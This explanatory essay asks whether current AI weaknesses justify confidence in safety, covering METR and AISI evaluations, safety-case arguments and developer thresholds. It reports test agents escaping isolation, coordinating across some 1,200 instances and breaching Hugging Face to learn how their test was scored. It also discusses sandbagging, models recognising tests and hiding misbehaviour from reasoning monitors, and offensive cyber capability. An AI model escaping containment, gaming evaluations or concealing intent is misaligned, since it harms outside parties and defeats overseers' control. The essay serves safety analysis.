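Several people who had expected little acceleration changed their minds after METR's assessment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the assessment made him think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. *AI 2027* forecast a speed-up of this size only in early 2027, so progress may be a few months ahead of the scenario on this measure, although the scenario had predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

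Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" this definition, Cotra reports. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the definition, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

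For superintelligence to arrive within a year or two, the speed-up that METR measured would have to keep growing and extend from tasks that a program can grade to the kinds of judgement that models still lack. Anthropic's figures show the share of research that Claude leads rising from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Benjamin Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated that rise to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But the rise doesn't show how long the remaining three-quarters will take, because researchers hand over the easiest tasks first, and the last part of the work is likely to be the hardest to automate.

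### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Anthropic's next models should show whether progress has really sped up from the old pace of about 15 points a year, because the interpretations predict different gains over the next six months.

| Interpretation of METR's graph | Points gained in six months |
|---|---|
| METR's trend continues | 14.5 |
| A jump at Mythos, then 1.63 times the old pace | 12.4 |
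| A jump at Mythos, then 1.4 times the old pace | 10.7 |
| Only a jump, then the old pace | 7.6 |

The first and last rows differ by seven points, which is enough to tell them apart. Neighbouring interpretations in the first three rows differ by only about two points, roughly the gap between two rival models, so we probably won't be able to tell them apart after six months. The comparison also has to use models from training runs of similar size, because another very large run could cause another jump.

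Whether the speed-up keeps growing matters more to the question of a runaway than how large it is now. If Anthropic's pace rises to three or four times its old pace while hiring and computing power follow their previous trends, Naam's case will be very hard to defend. If it falls back towards 1.2 times, METR probably overestimated AI's contribution. Similar acceleration at OpenAI and Google would count against explanations specific to Anthropic, and acceleration on tasks that need human judges would remove the most important limit on METR's result.

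A developer could also test directly whether newer models speed up its research by randomly assigning some teams its newest model and others one from a year earlier. If the teams with the newer model found improvements two or three times as fast, that would be far better evidence than a Slack poll. But the developer would have to slow down some of its own research, and because teams share their discoveries, the difference between them would probably understate the benefit.

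## Can a system with serious weaknesses still do serious harm?

Even if some of AI's weaknesses last for years, the argument from present weakness still depends on its second premise, that a catastrophe would require the abilities AI lacks. Marcus rejected that premise in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay from shortly after GPT-4's release, even though he thought language models had little to do with general intelligence. He worried about "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems with huge numbers of users and access to other software. He argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", since people of ordinary intelligence have caused many disasters and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could, in principle, destroy the world.

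A flawed system can do serious harm if it has enough access, because its mistakes then have larger consequences. It could also be weak in general but very strong in one dangerous field, or fail most of the time but try so often that it eventually succeeds.

### Strength in one dangerous field

Hacking is the clearest example. It suits current AI for much the same reason that mathematics does, since a program can usually check whether an attempt worked. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged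 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts make a small sample, so the improvement on the first simulation could be partly luck. But Mythos Preview also solved all six shorter exercises that AISI expected to take an expert more than eight hours each, and it did so every time.

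Agents at OpenAI, by contrast, still failed at most of their researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Part of the difference must come from AISI's exercises being self-contained and having a clear goal. Still, a model's average reliability can badly understate its reliability at hacking. Even before Mythos Preview, the time horizon at 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months on AISI's exercises, while it hardly grew on OpenAI's own research between March and October.

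AISI's two simulated networks were easy targets in some ways. Mythos Preview started with access to the networks, nobody was defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

In December, AISI published results from a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attacks. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and a setup mistake gave the models an easier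 starting position than AISI intended.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. An attacker who can choose among thousands of organisations can pick one without a capable security team.

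Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* describes a good reply from sceptics. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. This shows that ability alone isn't enough, since an attacker also needs a motive and a way around the developer's safeguards, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. But a short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of rare events. If the chance of a cyber catastrophe were 10% a year, three months would still pass without one 97% of the time.

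The safeguards may also protect people only for a while. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's tests. By July 2026, AISI found that the gap had narrowed, but it cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jump in ability.

### Mistakes where people depend on AI

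Marcus's worry applies to systems that are not especially good at anything dangerous. One objection is that people won't rely on a system they know is unreliable. Hospitals, for example, have been slow to let software read scans unsupervised. But that caution works best when the system is plainly bad, because people then check its work.

A more accurate system can let more mistakes through if people check it less. Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Staff check every decision and catch 95% of the mistakes, so five reach the public. A newer version gets only 20 wrong, and the staff trust it enough to check just one decision in ten. They now catch about two of the 20 mistakes, so about 18 reach the public, more than three times as many as before.

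Mistakes like these become more serious when many organisations use the same model. People usually make rare errors at different times, but a thousand companies running the same model can all fail together if they all face a situation it handles badly.

Still, most mistakes of this kind would not cause a catastrophe, however common they were. To cause one, a system would have to control something capable of catastrophic harm or start a chain of events that people failed to stop. Marcus imagined terrorists using AI-written propaganda in a way that led to nuclear war, but admitted that he had "no earthly idea" how likely any of his scenarios were. His argument establishes that a disaster wouldn't require general intelligence, but not that one is likely. People can largely prevent such disasters by not giving unreliable systems dangerous powers.

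### Many cheap attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Mythos Preview's first result was 3 successes in 10 attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The table also includes a much weaker system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

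| Attempts | System that succeeds 30% of the time | System that succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 83% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 95% |

The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the harder network was $168. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, which many criminal groups could afford. A 99% failure rate is therefore not by itself a reason to consider a system harmless.

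However, the formula's result is uncertain when the success rate comes from only ten trials. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from about 29% to over 99%.

Repeated attempts also often fail for the same reason. AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times against the same network, so each attempt may well have had roughly the same chance of success, but other networks differ. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time against half of all companies and never against the other half. Its average success rate is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts on a randomly chosen company succeeds is only 49%, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's harder network. It may have lacked an ability that the newer models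 had, and if so, another hundred runs wouldn't have helped.

Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Suppose the defender notices each failure with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of success within *n* attempts becomes

*p* × (1 − *r*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

| Chance of noticing each failure | 30% success rate, up to 5 attempts | 1% success rate, up to 300 attempts |
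|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 95% |
| 10% | 73% | 9% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 1% |

Even poor detection almost eliminates the danger from the weaker system, because hundreds of its failures would have to go unnoticed. Good detection helps much less against the stronger system. The lack of defenders in AISI's simulations therefore matters a lot, though less as models improve.

Detection also protects only the organisation that detects the attack. An attacker who doesn't care which company it breaks into can try 300 of them once each. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is back to 95%, unless the companies that notice the first attempts warn the others quickly. An attacker who wants to disable a particular power station can't spread its attempts across targets in this way.

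Defenders can make many cheap attempts too. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, cites Drew Breunig's observation that AISI's results kept improving as it spent more. Breunig concluded that protecting a system requires spending more on finding its flaws than attackers will. If one run has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, an owner who makes 300 runs before release has a 95% chance of finding it and can then fix it. This favours large companies that control their own software over, say, a small hospital that runs old programs nobody maintains.

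### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, involved a dangerous strength, poor judgement and thousands of failed attempts. It began during a routine test in which OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The models in the test rarely gave up, even when an exercise seemed impossible, and some looked for a way to cheat.

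OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to reach one another and the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed, based on six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand records of the agents' work. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on their shared message board took part. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

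The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Most already had the answers the exercises asked for, but they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they found those answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores. A system with better judgement would probably have stopped much earlier. In this case, a weakness helped cause the harm, which is the opposite of what people reassured by the weaknesses of today's systems would expect.

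Most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but enough worked for the agents to get in. The failures mattered less because the agents shared discoveries, so one could continue from where another had succeeded. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones its members probably could not have reached alone.

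The breach was serious but far from catastrophic. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to limited internal data and passwords or other login details. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The only customer data affected was five datasets containing solutions to hacking exercises, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The agents also got into four accounts on other services.

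The damage stayed limited, but it might have been worse if the agents' runs had lasted longer or the agents had found what they were looking for. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from AI, then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen login details. AI also helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. But by the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had already ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack had produced nothing useful for cheating. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in the agents' activity to the ended runs and the lack of useful results.

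OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack. By then agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for instance, a security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took that service offline on 5 July after finding a more serious compromise, and resumed testing two days later.

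Some details support a calmer view. A Hugging Face employee told readers of the company's report that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulated the result, though a person who wanted to cause damage would have no reason to use that setting. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that only the speed and autonomy were new, and that ordinary precautions, such as limiting what each login can do, were still the right defence. These details suggest that defenders can prevent many such attacks, but they don't show that the agents were too weak to do more.

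The problem wasn't limited to OpenAI. On 28 July, AISI's security staff detected unusual data leaving its systems during another routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Both cases came from tests with some safeguards turned off, so they may be weak evidence of how often public products behave this way. But they show that even organisations that study dangerous abilities can fail to contain them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator of that attack called it a major warning shot and speculated that it "might be the last one we get".

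### Where physical skill gets in the way

The best evidence that a weakness can protect people comes from biology. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus needs laboratory skills as well as knowledge, and a language model can't handle the equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI could help beginners. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI, and the rest could also use frontier models from three companies, with safety filters turned off.

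After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far too small to suggest that AI had helped or hindered them. In surveys, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may learn some laboratory skills better from watching a person than from reading instructions. Beginners may also struggle to notice when a model's answer is wrong.

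Participants could retry each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, but 94% still failed to complete the core sequence. A failed experiment can take days of a person's time, whereas an AI agent can start again immediately after a failed hacking attempt.

However, the trial doesn't rule out a useful amount of help. So few people succeeded that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from about 7% to 12%. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for example, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. That is modest help at most, and someone working alone would also have to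 obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

AISI's research in the same year was more worrying. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that beginners in AISI's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The plan-writing result doesn't contradict the trial, since people can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out. The internal studies are harder to reconcile with the trial, and the article doesn't give enough detail to judge them against a randomised trial of 153 people.

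Hong and colleagues' trial is the better evidence about beginners using the models of mid-2025. They warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, because models and people's skill in using them will improve. It also doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might need help only with the parts AI does well.

### What a catastrophe would require

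Whether AI's weaknesses prevent a catastrophe depends on the route, and on whether people can supply the missing ability.

| Possible route | What current AI lacks | Does the weakness block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner makes a dangerous virus with AI's help | Physical skill | Largely, in mid-2025, but less so if a trained person takes part |
| Attackers disable essential services on a large scale | Proven success against active defenders | Partly, and less than in April 2026 |
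| People give AI control over something like nuclear weapons | Reliability | No, because the weakness is the source of the danger |
| AI permanently escapes human control | Long-term planning and secure access to computers and money | Probably, though this evidence is ageing |

A person who misuses AI can choose the goal, judge the results and do the physical work, so the model only has to be good at what the person can't do. AISI didn't measure how much the newest models could help a human attacker, and it noted that a person steering an agent could get better results than the agent alone. Tests of what AI can do without help may therefore understate the danger from people who misuse it.

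A cyberattack would also need more than access to a network to cause a catastrophe. To cause mass death, an attacker would probably have to disrupt hospitals, electricity or water in many places and keep them from recovering. That takes planning and knowledge of physical equipment, and operators can sometimes switch to backups or manual control. The second simulation that Mythos Preview completed in May was an attack on industrial systems, so models are beginning to show some of the skills needed. But it succeeded only three times, against an undefended simulation, and shutting down a country's power supply would be much harder.

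Escaping human control without a person's help would be the hardest way for an AI system to do serious harm, because it would have to keep working towards a goal for months while people tried to shut it down. In AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In December 2025, AISI still considered models unlikely to copy themselves this way in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep new computing resources.

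The Hugging Face agents got further than people might have expected from that judgement. They divided up work, recruited one another and kept a shared project going for days. They also got in each other's way and pursued a pointless goal, and their effort collapsed when the coordinators' runs ended. They all ran on computers that OpenAI paid for and could turn off. To escape control permanently, they would have needed their own computers and a way to keep paying for them after OpenAI noticed.

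## When does a weakness show that a system is safe?

A weakness is a good reason for confidence provided someone has shown that it blocks a route to catastrophe. Engineers have a method for this called a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Companies in six British industries present their evidence this way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what such arguments could look like for AI.

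The *inability argument* is that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues compare the AI system to a robber near a diamond. The diamond is safe without a lock if the robber is an infant, but if he is an adult, it may be safe only because he is in jail. The jail case corresponds to a *control argument*, which is that the system could do harm but safeguards prevent it.

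The inability argument is the most careful form of the argument from present weakness. It replaces "X" with a particular ability that a particular harm requires, and the vague "for as long as matters" with a *deployment window*, the period during which the developer plans to use the system.

### What the developer has to show

In simplified form, a developer has to defend four claims:

1. Anyone who used the system to cause this harm would have to take one of these routes.
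2. Each route requires an ability that certain test tasks also require.
3. The system fails those tasks, even when skilled people try hard to make it succeed.
4. It will go on failing them throughout the deployment window.

Testers can't safely ask a model to make a real weapon, so they use *proxy tasks*. To test whether a system could support itself on the internet and gather power, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether it can open an account on a website for paid piecework, since a model that fails couldn't earn money there.

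Passing a proxy test must be easier than causing the harm it represents, so a model that passes may still be safe, but the developer needs another argument to show it. Failure on an easy proxy gives strong reassurance, but models soon pass easy proxies. If the developer then switches to a harder test and the model fails, this may prove little, because causing the harm might be easier than passing the new test.

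The first claim is hard to establish because testers will miss some routes. Few people would have listed "attacks another company to find out how a test is scored" before OpenAI's agents did it. Testers also have to include routes in which a person supplies the ability the model lacks.

Small doubts about each route add up, so being 99% sure that each one is closed may not be enough. If there are ten routes and the doubts are independent, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is open. The chance of catastrophe is lower, since somebody still has to take an open route, but it could still be well above the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable chance.

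### Getting the model's best performance

A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it once. Proving that it lacks one is harder, because testers may have failed to draw out the model's best performance, a task safety researchers call *elicitation*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. If 80% had been the danger level, testers using the first harness would have declared the model safe, while those using the second would not.

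Clymer and colleagues recommend *fine-tuning*, a short period of extra training. The testers do the proxy tasks themselves, record how they did them, and train the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the tasks, at least by those methods. But it may also fail because there were too few recordings or because it would do better with a different method. If the model learns quickly, the testers may not know whether the ability was hidden or new, but this hardly matters, because somebody else with access to the model could train it too. Clymer and colleagues admit that nobody yet understands well when fine-tuning is reliable.

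Testers also need enough attempts. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures in a row, the upper limit is 1%, and even that can be dangerous when the model can try many times and nobody is watching. So failure at the complete task is often weak evidence of safety. It is more reassuring if the model also fails at much easier versions of the task.

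### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's share sale prospectus disclosed that some models behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. This makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though it doesn't show that any of these models hid one.

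Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 95% of the time if the model tries. If the test doesn't detect the ability, the chance that the model has it falls to about 0.6%. But if a model with the ability would hold back half the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 5.5%.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI model to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. This check, described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a list of questions meant to uncover anything that could make the results misleading.

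This method works only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol to produce better-looking reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught them. METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Testing a model just before release can't show whether it behaves well or hides its misbehaviour, so METR thinks outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

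### How large the margin has to be

The margin of safety is the distance between what a model can do and the level at which it would be dangerous. Measured in months of progress, it is

margin = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ measured level).

Suppose a harm requires a time horizon of 32 hours, and horizons double every four months. A model with a measured horizon of 4 hours is three doublings short, so its margin is 12 months.

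The developer then has to subtract any improvement that others could make without building a better model. Suppose the best available prompting and software would add the equivalent of three months of progress to what the testers achieved, and tools invented during the deployment window would add another three. After this subtraction, the first model in the table still has a margin of six months, but that margin disappears with its successors.

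| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Margin | Margin minus six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Now | 4 hours | 12 months | 6 months |
| B | 4 months later | 8 hours | 8 months | 2 months |
| C | 8 months later | 16 hours | 4 months | −2 months |

Model C reaches only half the dangerous level in the test, but better tools could make up the difference, so the developer can no longer cite the model's weakness as evidence that it is safe.

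Measurement error can use up the margin sooner. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate, or almost ten months of progress at this pace. With that much uncertainty, even Model A would fail. The Decoder reported that METR said its tasks could still identify a model much more capable than the best known ones, but METR gave no precise estimates above 16 hours. It could therefore have noticed a huge leap but could not have shown that a model was, say, four months short of a dangerous level.

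The argument also stops holding eventually for a model that never changes, because people keep finding better ways to use it. Clymer and colleagues want the model monitored continuously and reassessed before a developer extends the deployment window. A developer can withdraw a model it still controls when the safety margin runs out, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so its margin has to be large enough to cover every later improvement in tools.

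Developers sometimes apply a safety conclusion to future models in advance. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion also applied to later models within a stated scope. This is reasonable for a minor update. But if the scope depends on how capable the new model is, someone has to test that model to know whether the old conclusion applies.

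Running new tests on every model takes a lot of work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 but only two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These counts show that most new models don't get a full METR report. The drop doesn't necessarily mean METR did less work, because it also spent part of 2026 on longer assessments of developers.

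### How quickly developers crossed their thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI has two for cyber capability, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026 it treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model.

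The High and Critical designations came less than seven months apart. GPT-5.3-Codex might not have fully reached High when OpenAI applied that label, in which case the climb from High to Critical took even less time.

In both cases, OpenAI took stronger precautions when it could no longer show that a model wasn't dangerous, rather than waiting for proof that it was. Once the inability argument no longer held for Astra, OpenAI needed a control argument, so it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

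Anthropic went through a similar change with biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the company's first model to need AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, after evaluators found that it might help beginners build such weapons. The later trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that Anthropic may have acted before the danger was real, but could not settle the question.

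By June 2026, Anthropic was making a narrower claim about what its models could not do. It judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not crossed the threshold for *novel* chemical or biological weapons. In September it also placed Claude Opus 5.5 below that threshold. Neither judgement rules out the possibility that the models could help someone make a known weapon. To prevent that, Anthropic relies on filters that block dangerous answers.

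From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was serious, though less dangerous than it would have been in the public product, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. Anthropic overlooked the gap for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A control argument holds only while the safeguards work, whereas an inability argument would have held despite this mistake, because a model that can't help with weapons doesn't need a filter.

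*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments, which claim that a system is not capable of causing serious harm, and would need other kinds once their systems crossed dangerous thresholds. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments highly for strength and immediate usability, but poorly for how well they would work on more powerful systems. In March 2024 they thought tests strongly suggested that AI systems could not escape to an unmonitored server. By July 2026, agents had broken out of a test and taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

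### A survey of 16 people

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an inability argument can reach a correct conclusion on poor evidence. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It used AI research as an early indicator for other sciences because AI research is the field it understands best.

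Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had already passed most of its tests of autonomous work. The most important question was whether modest improvements to its tools would let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with the three months serving as a safety margin.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence was inadequate. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

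Five of the 16 first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic originally counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic didn't ask the other eleven to reconsider, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring.

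METR also thought Anthropic had tried to rule out the wrong ability, because AI could speed up progress enormously without completely replacing researchers. For example, it could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR later found that Claude was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, which strongly supports this objection.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Both are good evidence, but the evidence from public use couldn't have justified releasing the model, because it existed only after Anthropic had done so.

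The conclusion also went out of date quickly. METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR said its review did not apply to that model. So when METR published in May, its reassurance didn't cover Anthropic's strongest known model.

In June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because the long-term trend gave no reason to expect such a large leap. The argument that the model lacked this capability therefore depended partly on progress continuing at its usual pace. It would have been weakest if progress had suddenly accelerated, which is the case that matters most.

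### A threshold of 2 and a measurement of 1.97

In its August risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than in February. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that Anthropic was now measuring its progress against the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which it had not yet met.

Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR analysed the company's private data and got 1.97. That is only 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so the data couldn't rule out that Anthropic had crossed it. The result therefore doesn't meet the standard of an inability argument, which requires failure with a margin.

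Anthropic's August statement may have been right when it was made, because its report covered the period to mid-July and METR's data included models that finished training later. If so, the statement became doubtful within about three months.

Mowshowitz reports that Cotra read METR's assessment to mean Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and Anthropic later agreed in its share-sale filing. The company had planned to make its models much harder to steal by this point, and to monitor its internal AI development closely. In the filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

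Crossing this threshold doesn't mean that a catastrophe is close, because developers set thresholds early to leave time to respond. An AI that doubles the pace of research may still be far from able to take over the work. But after crossing the threshold, Anthropic could no longer argue that its models were too weak to need the stronger safeguards.

### Do the thresholds move?

Critics complain that developers change their thresholds as models approach them. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. According to Obsolete, this meant specifying both the abilities that would trigger Level 4 and detailed tests to give warning of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, its policy described the abilities in general terms but didn't include the detailed tests.

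An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. An October 2024 revision had changed the levels into increasingly strict sets of safeguards, which the company did not have to define so far ahead. Anthropic also pointed out that it had published the revisions, although its main list of changes didn't clearly mention the dropped promise.

There is a good case for letting developers revise their thresholds, because they wrote the first ones before anyone had seen the models they would apply to, and some turned out to be hard to measure. In spring 2025, Anthropic's threshold for stronger security included fully automating the job of an entry-level researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The threshold it used in August 2026, a doubling of progress, can be reached well before that, so it gives an earlier warning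 in this respect. It also addresses METR's objection about partial automation.

But the company that decides whether to change a threshold also has a commercial interest in not crossing it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic can rewrite its policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. He treats the policy as a plan of action and thinks nobody should rely on it as a set of commitments. Anthropic could answer much of this complaint by announcing a new threshold before testing the next model, and then reporting the results against both the old and new thresholds. Readers could then see whether the change had affected the conclusion.

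Clymer and colleagues propose a stronger check. Outside experts would write a *risk case*, the best argument that a system is dangerous, and regulators would weigh it against the developer's safety case. METR's reviews come closest to this, but the developers still have considerable power over them. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report, though it removed nothing. OpenAI had the right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

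## How much precaution does an uncertain trend justify?

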